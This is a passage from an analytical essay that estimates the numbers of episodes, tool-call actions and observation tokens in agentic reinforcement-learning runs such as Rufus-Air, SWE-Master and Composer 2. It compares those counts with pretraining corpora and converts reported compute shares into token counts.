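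Reinforcement learning can also change the division, and may even remove the actions. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models that could run code while solving problems. The strongest ones thought for longer before each call and made fewer calls. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasoned at length before this training, hardly used the tool at first, and its average number of calls then drifted to zero, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. The run had then become the reasoning-only training described in the previous section. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by first training the model on recordings of tool use.

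### New tokens and tokens read again

In the invented episode, adding up the full input at every turn gave more than three times the number of new tokens. In longer episodes the gap is much wider. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of how tools shape the behaviour of coding agents, keeps the quantities apart with three sums over an episode's turns:

- Input tokens = sum of the lengths of the task and all earlier outputs and observations, as sent at each turn
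- Output tokens = sum of the lengths of the model's outputs
- Observation tokens = sum of the lengths of the environment's replies

The second and third sums count each token once. The first counts a token again every time the model receives it.

Suppose an episode has 40 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, counting both the model's output and the reply. The episode then contains 40,000 new tokens. At turn 2 the model rereads 1,000 tokens, at turn 3 it rereads 2,000, and by turn 40 it rereads 39,000. The rereading comes to

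1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 39) = 780,000 tokens

so the agent reads about 800,000 tokens in an episode that contains 40,000. With n turns of equal length, the ratio of tokens reread to new tokens is (n − 1) ÷ 2. Twice as many turns means twice as many new tokens but about four times as much rereading.

For DeepSeek's training episodes, multiplying the average number of turns by the average context gives about 1.0 million tokens read per episode in the 32K set, 2.7 million in the 48K set and 5.1 million in the 64K set. These totals are 36, 62 and 92 times the number of new tokens. They are approximate because multiplying the averages ignores any link between an episode's number of turns and its context.

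Rereading earlier tokens takes far less computation than the number of tokens suggests, because the system stores the intermediate results for those tokens and loads them instead of recomputing them. Wu and colleagues calculate that, in the 64K set, 98.7% of each input came from this store. The model uses the old text at every turn, but rereading it adds no new observations from the environment.

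Published token counts often combine new tokens with context that the model processes again at each iteration. Bouzenia and Pradel, for example, count everything the model writes plus the full input at each iteration. By that measure, AutoCodeRover used an average of 23,000 tokens per episode, RepairAgent 220,000 and OpenHands 1.2 million. OpenHands needed about 29 iterations, so it processed around 41,000 tokens in each. If its context grew steadily, an average episode contained at most about 80,000 new tokens.

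*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.44 billion tokens for 3,000 benchmark episodes with OpenHands. That is 1.15 million per episode, close to the earlier average, and almost certainly counts text again each time the model rereads it. If the episodes resembled those in the earlier study, they would contain at most about 240 million tokens of new text.

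METR, an organisation that tests AI models, let OpenAI's o3 use even more tokens, about 16 million per task in one of its test suites, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). This limit covers input and output together, and a typical attempt may have used less. Ord guesses that about 1 million of the tokens were output.

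An agent that added 1,000 tokens per turn and reread its whole history each time would process 16 million tokens in about 180 turns, but only 180,000 of them would be new. For o3 to write a million tokens within the same 16 million, it would need much longer turns or software that removed old reasoning from the context. New text could therefore be a sixteenth of the total or a ninetieth. Multiplying 16 million by the number of training episodes would measure the text processed rather than the new text.

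### Actions that look and actions that change something

Listing a directory, opening a file or searching the web shows an agent more of its environment without changing it. Editing a file, installing a package or updating a database changes the environment and may affect later observations. In the earlier example of the misbehaving build, clearing the cache changes the environment, while reading the logs does not.

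Both kinds of action give the agent some control over what it sees. A search agent chooses its queries, whereas a model in pretraining does not choose which page comes next. But the pages the agent retrieves are still records that other people made, so a search is interventional experience only in the weak sense that the results depend on the query.

Running a program falls somewhere between the two. A test may change no files, but it is still a small experiment, because the agent chooses an input and observes what the program does with it. An edit may return only a confirmation that the file has changed, and the agent learns what the edit did when it runs the program afterwards. Getting evidence about the effect of a change therefore usually takes at least two actions, and a count of edits alone would include many whose effects the agent never saw.

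Bouzenia and Pradel give the most direct measurements, though from benchmark runs. They classify 23% of actions as writing a fix, 20% as running tests, 20% as explaining and 18% as exploring files. The remaining 19% are searching, locating code, reproducing the bug and tidying up. Explaining means writing a description, which gets no response from the environment, so it doesn't count as an action here. Without it, writing fixes makes up about 29% of the actions, running tests 25% and exploring files 22%.

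The mix of actions changes as an episode goes on. Half of OpenHands' first few actions were exploring and searching, but in the last fifth of an episode 75% were writing fixes, reproducing the bug or running tests. A limit that cuts episodes short may therefore remove code changes and tests more often than exploring and searching. The three agents also differ in whether they see the results of their changes. RepairAgent has to run the tests after every fix. OpenHands sometimes wrote several fixes in a row without testing them. AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch, so it gets no feedback on whether the patch worked.

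The proportions of reasoning, actions and observations in one agent's episodes are a poor guide to those in another's. Ma and colleagues compared runs of the same language model in six to eight frameworks. Depending on the model and the measure, the choice of framework accounted for 17–90% of the variation in features of the agents' actions.

In some training runs, the agent's actions cannot change the environment. Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, trained models on three kinds of task and recorded their tool calls. The database tasks used only queries that read data, so none of the calls changed the environment. The video tasks had two tools that altered the agent's workspace, one for loading a video and one for preparing it. The terminal tasks allowed any command, including installations and compilations. All three count as agentic reinforcement learning, but the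 same number of tool calls can include different numbers of changes to the environment.

An attempted change can also be informative when it fails. In the businesses that Zeng and colleagues simulate, the database enforces the rules. If an agent tries to make a forbidden booking, the database rejects it and returns an error that identifies the rule and gives a hint. The designers start many tasks one step away from such a limit so that agents will run into it. An accepted entry can have further effects, such as an automatic deduction from the inventory. Counting only successful changes would leave out the refusals, which are direct evidence of the consequences of an agent's actions.

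Some replies come from a simulation instead of a working environment. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, used another language model to simulate tool responses. Those replies depend on the agent's action, but they are predictions that the second model learned to make largely from text.

### Repeated and failed actions

With group sampling, eight copies of a coding agent may start from the same point, list the same directory and open the same file. If the developer goes through the tasks ten times, 80 episodes start from that point, and the log contains 80 copies of the initial directory listing.

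Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured this repetition because they wanted to avoid waiting for repeated tool calls. Agents spent 7–43% of an average episode waiting for tools, depending on the kind of task. The researchers' program stores the result of each call together with the calls that led up to it. When an agent in a later or parallel episode on the same task makes the same call after the same history, the program returns the stored result. The share of calls answered from storage therefore measures exact repetition in training.

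| Training tasks | Model size (parameters) | Episodes per task | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, easy | 4 billion | 80 | 20.2% |
| Terminal, easy | 14 billion | 40 | 25.3% |
| Terminal, medium | 4 billion | 80 | 14.2% |
| Terminal, medium | 14 billion | 40 | 16.7% |
| Database queries | 7 billion | 50 | 33.1% |
| Video questions | 30 billion | 40 | 64.3% |

During training, the rates rose from 27% to 57% on the database tasks and from 34% to 74% on the video tasks as the store of earlier calls grew. On the terminal tasks, the larger model repeated earlier calls more often, even though it had half as many episodes per task. The video tasks had the highest rate, partly because they offered few tools and partly because the program could ignore earlier calls that had only read information.

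For the terminal tasks, these percentages are too low as a measure of near-copies. The program treated every command as one that might have changed the environment, so it counted two readings of the same file as different if only one agent had printed the date first. The percentages are probably too high as a guide to long episodes, because agents starting from the same point are most alike in their first few calls. The terminal episodes were limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for little beyond those calls. In an episode of 157 turns, they are a much smaller part.

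Agents also repeat actions within an episode. In Bouzenia and Pradel's benchmark runs, the second action repeated the first in 10.6% of consecutive pairs for RepairAgent, 5.6% for AutoCodeRover and 1.2% for OpenHands. RepairAgent, which used the older model GPT-3.5, repeated actions about twice as often in failed episodes as in successful ones. The result of one action had little or no effect on the next in 5–6% of cases for RepairAgent and OpenHands, and in 26% for AutoCodeRover.

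Many tool calls fail. In the training runs of Yu and colleagues, just over 70% of calls ran correctly when models reasoned at length before acting. The share was substantially lower for models that made frequent calls with little thought.

Some of these failures are useful, so they should not all be subtracted as waste. Ma and colleagues count a failed test as an error, although an agent often needs to see that failure after an edit. They found no consistent link between errors and results. 47 combinations of model and framework solved more problems when they met fewer errors, and 48 solved more when they met more.

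Repetition affects the count less than rereading does. Even on the video tasks, removing every exact repeat would reduce the number of actions by a factor of less than three, whereas counting tokens read as new tokens would inflate DeepSeek's episodes by a factor of 36 to 92. Storing results also makes the total depend on where actions are logged. On the video tasks, the models made nearly three times as many calls as the tools carried out, so a log kept by the tools would show far fewer actions than a log of the models' output.

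## Totals for whole agent training runs in open models

Developers of open models often publish the number of tasks per step, episodes per task and steps, which together give the number of episodes in a run. The average number of actions per episode and the split between the model's own tokens and the environment's are harder to find. Below, a total is "reported" if the developers state it, "derived" if it follows from their published settings, and "assumed" if at least one factor is a guess or comes from a different run.

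The shares below are again fractions of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Using one of the other corpora in the first section instead could make a share up to 1.8 times as large, or less than half as large.

### Two small academic runs

Sometimes the settings alone are nearly enough. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. To avoid paying a search service, they had a second language model write the search results. Their cost estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model gives all three settings:

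64 questions × 5 episodes × 200 steps = 64,000 episodes

Sun and colleagues also put the number of search requests at about 64,000, which would have cost $586.70 from a commercial provider. That is one action per episode, a suspiciously exact match, and they may have calculated the number from the settings instead of logging the requests. The two complete episodes they print contain two searches each. If that were typical, the run would have had 128,000 actions.

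Each request returned five documents of about 30 words, or roughly 200 tokens in all:

64,000 requests × 200 tokens = 12.8 million observation tokens

This is slightly less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's corpus. The model itself wrote about 150 to 170 tokens in each printed episode. Allowing for shorter episodes with one search, it wrote perhaps 6 to 11 million tokens in the whole run.

Some of the replies were useless by design. To make the task gradually harder, Sun and colleagues raised the probability of a deliberately unhelpful reply from 0 to 75% over the run. At step i of m, the probability was

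0.75 × (4^(i/m) − 1) ÷ 3

which averages about 29%. The 12.8 million observation tokens therefore include nearly 4 million tokens of text that the second model wrote to be unhelpful.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 191 environments in which actions have lasting effects. Each environment is a program that simulates a service with its own database and rules. On average, an environment has about ten tools for looking things up and eight for making changes. The researchers also generated about 7,000 tasks. They used 140 environments to collect recordings for supervised training and the other 51 for reinforcement learning.

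None of these numbers is a count of actions. If the tasks were spread evenly, the 51 environments would have about 1,900 tasks, and the model could attempt each one many times. In a trial on 50 tasks, three models averaged 13 to 17 steps per episode when they reasoned before acting, and the smallest averaged 21 with its reasoning switched off. Each step in this setting is normally one tool call.

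A run of 64 tasks per step, with 8 episodes per task and up to 200 steps, would give

64 × 8 × 200 = 102,400 episodes at most

102,400 × 15 actions ≈ 1.5 million actions

Both totals depend on an assumed run size. At that size, the model would see each of the 1,900 tasks about seven times and attempt it more than 50 times in total. If replies averaged 100 to 500 tokens, the run would have 0.15 to 0.77 billion observation tokens.

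### Coding agents

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 32 billion parameters to repair software. Their four sources contain 27,661 tasks, for which they used about 13,000 prepared software environments. Each step of reinforcement learning used 128 episodes, 4 for each of 32 problems. An episode could last up to 150 turns and fill a context of 108,000 tokens.

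These settings give only a rate per step, so calculating a total would also require the number of steps. For every 100 steps, the run had 12,800 episodes and at most 1.92 million actions. The actual number of actions was probably well below that limit. Most successful episodes by two stronger models on these tasks took 20 to 60 turns, and episodes of that length would give 0.26 to 0.77 million actions per 100 steps.

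Successful episodes are a biased sample, because failures tend to run longer. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of episodes used up their turns or tokens before the model submitted a repair. Many of these episodes consisted of writing and rewriting tests, and in about 24% of them the model had already solved the problem. The average number of turns also rose during training, so an average from the first few steps would underestimate the run's total.

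Some observation tokens come from messages that don't describe the software. After each turn, the program adds a line stating how many turns remain. The model also receives a refusal if it tries to look up the project's history, which might contain the solution. At about 20 tokens per turn, the countdown would add 5 to 15 million tokens per 100 steps, a few per cent of all observation tokens.

*SWE-Master* reports about 60,000 training "instances", all from supervised training on recordings made by the stronger models. The team kept 12,567 recordings and went through them five times, which gives 62,835. At 20 to 60 turns each, the recordings contain 0.25 to 0.75 million actions. That is about as many as in 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but the stronger models took these actions, not the model being trained.

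For *Klear-AgentForge*, the Kuaishou team trained separate copies of its model on tool use, programming contests and software repair, then merged the copies' parameters. A total across these runs includes all the experience that shaped the released model, although no single copy was trained on all of it. For some tool-use tasks, the team also scored the model's next call by comparing it with a known correct one. This comparison doesn't require executing the call, so a count of the calls the model wrote could include some that returned no observation.

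### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, provides the most useful settings. It describes eight stages of training for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The first stage is supervised and the other seven use reinforcement learning, three of them with tools. The paper lists the number of tasks and episodes per step for every reinforcement learning stage.

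The general agent stage uses simulated services similar to those in *EnvScaler*. An agent might have to create a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, for example, and a program then checks the database. Each step has 48 tasks with 64 episodes per task:

48 × 64 × 68 steps = 208,896 episodes

There were about 2,000 tasks, so the model attempted each one about 100 times on average. The program discards groups in which all episodes succeed or all fail. If it replaced them with new groups, the average was higher.

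The average episode grew from about 14,000 tokens to about 16,500. Taking the midpoint gives

208,896 × 15,250 tokens ≈ 3.2 billion tokens

Chang and colleagues do not give an average number of tool calls for this stage. If the average were 10 to 20, an assumption based on the similar tasks in *EnvScaler*, the stage would include 2.1 to 4.2 million actions.

In the search agent stage, the model answers questions using a search engine, a tool that fetches web pages and a tool that runs Python code. Each step has 32 questions with 16 episodes per question:

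32 × 16 × 40 steps = 20,480 episodes

The researchers update the model twice per batch of episodes. They describe 512 episodes per "rollout step", which suggests that the 40 steps are batches rather than updates. If they were updates, the total number of episodes would be half as large.

The median successful episode had about 25 calls. If the mean were also 25, the total would be about 0.5 million actions, but unsuccessful episodes are often longer. By the end of training, a tenth of the successful episodes had more than 54 calls. An average of 40 would give 0.8 million actions, and the limit of 100 calls per episode caps the total at just over 2 million. Later tests with similar tools suggest that the number of turns here is nearly equal to the number of calls. On one set of search questions, the trained model averaged 75.3 turns with at least one call, and 75.1 calls.

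The median successful episode shrank from 42,000 to 33,000 tokens during training. If the mean for all episodes was 35,000 to 60,000 tokens, the search stage had 0.7 to 1.2 billion tokens in total.

Dividing these tokens between the model and the environment requires another assumption. In the data for the supervised stage, 39% of the tokens are instructions, user messages and tool results, and models wrote the rest. That data includes mathematics and ordinary chat, so the environment's share should be higher in agent episodes. In DeepSeek's agent training, it was at most about 80%. If the environment's share was between 40% and 80% here, the general agent stage had 1.3 to 2.5 billion observation tokens and the search stage had 0.3 to 1.0 billion. The estimate for the general agent stage may be too high, because its episode lengths could include the prompt, which describes all the available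 tools, about 35 in each environment.

The coding agent stage may have involved more actions than the other two together, but Chang and colleagues do not give its number of steps. Each step has 32 tasks with 32 episodes per task, or 1,024 episodes. The researchers used about 4,000 tasks and stopped when the available computing time ran out. One full pass through the tasks would take 125 steps:

1,024 × 125 = 128,000 episodes

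The researchers say only that episodes have "tens to hundreds of tool calls". Successful episodes in *SWE-Master* suggest a low estimate of about 20 calls per episode on average. For a high estimate, *Klear-AgentForge* reports 49 to 79 turns for two Claude models on benchmark repairs, depending on the model and its tools. At 20 to 80 calls per episode, one pass through the tasks would have 2.6 to 10 million actions. Chang and colleagues call the run short, so it may have covered only part of the tasks.

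The number of search questions, like the number of tasks, is a poor guide to the amount of training. The team started with 36,614 candidate questions and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without tools. The model then attempted each remaining question eight times with tools, to find those it could solve only occasionally. This took about 220,000 episodes, more than ten times as many as the search training itself. The team used these episodes only to choose about 2,200 questions, not to update the model. Training then ran for 40 steps of 32 questions each, so it used at most 1,280 of the chosen questions.

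Rufus-Air also had a stage of training on programming problems without tools. The first 23 steps had 8,192 answers each and the next 10 had 4,096:

23 × 8,192 + 10 × 4,096 = 229,376 answers

This happens to equal the number of episodes in the general and search agent stages combined, so comparing the two kinds of training by episodes would treat them as equal, although one had several million actions and the other had none. A further stage trained the model to follow instructions precisely. It had 90 steps of 4,096 responses, or 368,640 responses in total. At 3,600 to 5,400 tokens per response, that is 1.3 to 2.0 billion tokens, again with no actions.

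The model trained by imitation on 5 to 19 times as much text from other agents as it wrote itself in the general and search agent stages. The supervised data include 4.1 million recorded examples of other agents at work, in which the model learns to predict about 9.2 billion tokens of the agents' output. The researchers continued from a version of the model that had gone through the data about 1.6 times, so it had trained on about 14.7 billion such tokens. It then wrote between 0.8 and 2.7 billion tokens in the two agent stages.

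### Composer 2

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trained its model Composer 2 on a much larger system. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the method in detail, but its main text does not report the batch size, number of steps or total number of episodes. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It first continued the pretraining on a mixture of data that was mostly code. In a comparison, both Kimi's original corpus and the tokens Cursor added count as pretraining.

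The reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions of Cursor's own product. The model could read and edit files, run commands, search the code and search the web. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, and it used a fixed number of episodes per prompt. The calculation would therefore be simple if the company published both numbers:

episodes = prompts × episodes per prompt

By contrast, the number of tasks in Rufus-Air's general agent stage is a poor estimate of the number of episodes, because training repeated some tasks.

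Composer 2's episodes are harder to count for two reasons. The model can make several tool calls in a single turn, and the technical report calls the whole turn an "action", so a count of actions could be lower than the number of calls. The model also summarises its own work when an episode becomes too long for its context, which splits the episode into pieces, as in the training of GLM-5.2. A difficult task may involve several summaries, which add to the tokens the model writes. All the pieces share one final reward, so they count as a single episode.

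Cursor's training program nevertheless measures almost everything needed for a total. To discourage unnecessary work, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of x adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, an amount that falls as x grows. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, a unit adds 1 at the start of an episode and 0.1 when x is 99. Extra work is therefore penalized more heavily on an easy task, which might need only a few calls, than late in a long task with hundreds.

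The program has to count reasoning, actions and observations separately in every episode to calculate the penalty. Cursor could add up these counts to get the total of each for the whole run. Readers can't work out the counts from the penalty because the report's main text gives neither the weights nor typical values of x.

The capacity of Cursor's computing platform provides only a ceiling. Each episode runs in its own virtual machine, and each cluster on the platform can start more than 500 machines per second:

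500 × 86,400 seconds = 43.2 million machines per day

In a day at this rate, one cluster would start nearly 190 times as many machines as there were episodes in Rufus-Air's general and search agent stages. At 100 calls per episode, it would produce 4.3 billion actions. The platform has several clusters, so its total maximum is higher.

No cluster could keep starting 500 machines per second, because the number it can run at once is also limited. The report puts that limit in the hundreds of thousands. If it were 200,000, the cluster would fill in less than seven minutes. If each episode then lasted 90 minutes, the time limit in *SWE-Master*, the full cluster could complete 16 rounds a day, or 3.2 million episodes. The starting rate alone would allow 43.2 million a day, 13.5 times as many. Cursor needs the high starting rate because reinforcement learning launches many episodes in bursts.

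The model would also have to generate the tokens in these episodes. DeepSeek's longest agent episodes contained 16,000 to 28,000 generated tokens. At that length, 3.2 million episodes would require 51 to 90 billion tokens a day, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 26 to 70 billion in its entire training run. The supply of GPUs may therefore limit the number of episodes long before the supply of virtual machines does.

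The platform also runs agents for Cursor's customers, tests new versions of the model, and can copy a machine in the middle of an episode. *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short summary by Rush on Cursor's website, describes it as a platform for "running hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments". That figure is the platform's capacity, not the number of training tasks or episodes. Chang and colleagues, for example, built Amazon's system for around 10,000 simultaneous virtual machines, but each step of their coding agent stage used 1,024 episodes.

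Cursor found that an imprecise method of rounding numbers made training fail after about a hundred steps, so it presumably intended to train for longer than that. A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 episodes per step and 100 calls per episode, would have 100 million actions. Cursor's actual run could have been several times smaller or larger.

### The totals together

The table leaves out Composer 2 because these sources don't support a total for it. The token estimates for *SWE-Master* and Rufus-Air's coding stage use the per-turn averages from DeepSeek's agent training. The *EnvScaler* estimate assumes 100 to 500 tokens per action for the model's text as well as for the replies. Percentages are shares of 14.8 trillion tokens.

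| Run | Episodes | Actions | Observation tokens | Model-written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | 64,000 (derived) | about 64,000 (reported) | 13 million, 0.00009% (derived) | 6–11 million, 0.00004–0.00007% (assumed) |
| EnvScaler | at most 102,400 (assumed) | at most 1.5 million (assumed) | 0.15–0.77 billion, 0.001–0.005% (assumed) | 0.15–0.77 billion, 0.001–0.005% (assumed) |
| SWE-Master, per 100 steps | 12,800 (derived) | 0.26–0.77 million (assumed) | 0.11–0.47 billion, 0.0007–0.003% (assumed) | 0.04–0.14 billion, 0.0003–0.0009% (assumed) |
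| Rufus-Air, general agent | 208,896 (derived) | 2.1–4.2 million (assumed) | 1.3–2.5 billion, 0.009–0.017% (assumed) | 0.6–1.9 billion, 0.004–0.013% (assumed) |
| Rufus-Air, search agent | 20,480 (derived) | 0.5–0.8 million (assumed) | 0.3–1.0 billion, 0.002–0.007% (assumed) | 0.1–0.7 billion, 0.001–0.005% (assumed) |
| Rufus-Air, coding agent, one pass | 128,000 (assumed) | 2.6–10 million (assumed) | 1.1–6.2 billion, 0.007–0.042% (assumed) | 0.4–1.8 billion, 0.003–0.012% (assumed) |

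Only one action count in the table comes directly from the developers, and it may have been calculated rather than measured. The episode counts are much more reliable, because four of the six follow from published settings, apart from the choice of 100 steps for *SWE-Master*.

Rufus-Air is the largest of these runs. Its general and search agent stages had about 2.6 to 5 million actions and 1.6 to 3.5 billion observation tokens. A full pass of the coding stage would raise the totals to 5 to 15 million actions and 2.7 to 9.8 billion observation tokens. The table therefore suggests totals in the millions for actions, perhaps just over ten million, and in the billions for observation tokens. Across both Rufus-Air estimates, there is one action for every 1 to 6 million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus, and the observation tokens equal 0.01% to 0.07% of that corpus.

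Some assumptions matter little at this scale. Using a different pretraining corpus changes the shares by a factor of about two, and removing exact repeats would reduce the number of actions by less than a factor of three.

The length and number of episodes matter much more. DeepSeek's agents averaged 157 turns per episode under the highest context limit. If the 229,376 episodes in Rufus-Air's general and search agent stages had been that long, they would have contained about 36 million actions and 6.5 to 10 billion observation tokens, equal to 0.04–0.07% of the pretraining corpus.

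A developer with more computing power could also run more episodes. A hypothetical agent run with as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had answers, each as long as DeepSeek's longest agent episodes, would have

5.3 million × 157 ≈ 840 million actions

and 150 to 240 billion observation tokens, or 1.0–1.6% of the corpus. That is 170 to 320 times as many actions as in Rufus-Air's general and search agent stages. The larger number of episodes accounts for a factor of 23, and their greater length for a factor of 7 to 14.

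## Compute shares reported by frontier developers, converted into tokens

The developers of the strongest models do not publish how many tasks, episodes and steps they use in training. But several have said how much compute reinforcement learning took, usually as a share of pretraining compute or a multiple of an earlier run. Such a share can be converted into tokens with some assumptions about the hardware.

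Developers often report shares of "compute" without saying whether they mean floating-point operations (FLOP), GPU-hours or money. Sampling uses GPUs inefficiently, so reinforcement learning takes a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Cost is roughly proportional to GPU-hours.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, which left at most 10% for reinforcement learning and all other training.

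In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, he said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. These amounts are in dollars and may not describe any particular model. He was discussing reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, not agents.

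OpenAI showed a chart in its o3 livestream on which the final version of o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. The presenters did not say what the axis measured, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably the compute for reasoning training alone. On the same chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics competition, which is unlikely if the axis showed total training compute. OpenAI has not published either amount behind the tenfold ratio, and the ratio does not separate training with tools from training without them.

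At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. It did not say whether it measured compute in operations or GPU time. Grok 4 learned to use tools during reinforcement learning, but xAI did not say how much of the compute went to tool use.

In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. "Cost" here seems to mean GPU-hours or money. The budget covers all post-training, so the share spent on training agents was smaller.

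Cursor's statements come closest to describing agent training alone, because its models learn by working in simulated sessions of its coding tool. According to the web agency Digital Applied, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for Composer 1.5, and post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. The agency gives no unit.

Digital Applied (2026) reports an estimate by the education company DataCamp that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. This outside estimate may include continued pretraining on code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives no share, but it reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and announces a larger model that will use ten times more total compute. Neither number is enough to determine how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

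In November 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduced a broader estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. By this estimate, pretraining fell from 67% of the two companies' compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These percentages describe the two companies' total compute use in a given quarter and don't show how compute was divided in training any one model.

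Anthropic made the most recent statement on December 4, 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with much less, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

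"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. McCandlish also gave only an upper limit on the total, without dividing it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic published pretraining losses the same day, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that these do not depend on reinforcement learning, so they cannot be used to work out the split. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), but one environment can host anywhere from a handful of episodes to many thousands.

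### From compute to tokens

To process one token, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about four more. The usual rules of thumb, per active parameter and per token, are therefore:

- Pretraining on a token: 6 operations
- Sampling a token in an episode: 2 operations
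- Reading an observation token: 2 operations
- Updating the model on an episode: 6 operations

Every new token in an episode requires about 8 operations per active parameter, 2 during sampling and 6 in the update, whether it came from the model or the environment. The update has to process observations even if developers don't train the model to predict them, because the model's later tokens depend on them. Epoch AI's estimate of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning included only the 6 operations for the update. Including sampling raises it to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

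If a developer reports compute in operations, the conversion is short. Let r be the operations used in reinforcement learning divided by those used in pretraining. Then

reinforcement learning tokens per pretraining token = r × 6 ÷ 8

The number of parameters cancels out because the developer uses the same model for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If both stages used the same number of operations, there would be 0.75 reinforcement learning tokens for each pretraining token.

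GPU-hours require one more quantity, the speed of sampling. Let k be the number of times longer a GPU takes to sample a token than to read one. If reading a token takes one unit of time, and training runs at the same efficiency as reading, then:

- A pretraining token takes 3 units
- An observation token takes 1 + 3 = 4 units
- A token the model writes takes k + 3 units

Let R be the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning divided by those of pretraining, and o the share of episode tokens that are observations. The conversion becomes

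reinforcement learning tokens per pretraining token = R × 3 ÷ [(1 − o) × k + o + 3]

The 3 on top is the time for one pretraining token, and the expression in brackets is the average time for one token in an episode.

The formula assumes that the developer uses the same kind of GPU in both stages and updates the model once on each token. It also leaves out the compute for reprocessing earlier text and the extra arithmetic that attention requires in a long context. All of these simplifications except the one about GPUs make the result too high.

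### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens, then spends the same number of GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. Assume the GPUs run at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed in training and reading, and at 4% in sampling, so k = 10. The 40% figure is the top of Epoch AI's 30–40% range for large-scale training.

If the model writes every token, o = 0 and the formula gives

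3 ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.23

reinforcement learning tokens for each pretraining token, or 3.5 trillion in total. In a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, these would all be reasoning tokens and short answers, with no actions or observations.

Suppose instead that 60% of the tokens are observations, which is within the range of 51–80% estimated for DeepSeek's agent training. Then

3 ÷ (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 + 3) = 0.39

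which makes 5.9 trillion tokens. The total is larger because GPUs read observations much faster than they sample text. About 3.6 trillion of the tokens are observations, and the model writes the other 2.4 trillion. If 29–68% of the model's text is reasoning, as in the benchmark runs with Gemma and Qwen, the run has 0.7 to 1.6 trillion reasoning tokens.

The number of actions in a given number of tokens depends on how many tokens each action takes, counting the reasoning, the call and the reply. DeepSeek's agent training averages about 360 to 480 tokens per turn, calculated by dividing total tokens by the number of turns. Cursor describes episodes that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and include hundreds of tool calls, or roughly 1,000 tokens per call. Lambert guesses that long episodes at Microsoft AI contain millions of tokens. The median software engineering episode there has 249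 turns, so one million tokens would be about 4,000 per turn, though Lambert's guess may include text the model rereads.

| For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens | All tokens model-written | 60% observations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning tokens | 3.5 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| Reasoning tokens | 3.5 trillion | 0.7–1.6 trillion |
| Observation tokens | 0 | 3.6 trillion |
| Actions at 400 tokens each | 0 | 15 billion |
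| Actions at 1,000 tokens each | 0 | 5.9 billion |
| Actions at 4,000 tokens each | 0 | 1.5 billion |

At 1,000 tokens per action, the agent takes one action for every 2,500 pretraining tokens. The estimate for Rufus-Air was one action for every 1 to 6 million pretraining tokens. Observation tokens equal 24% of the pretraining corpus, compared with at most 0.07% for Rufus-Air.

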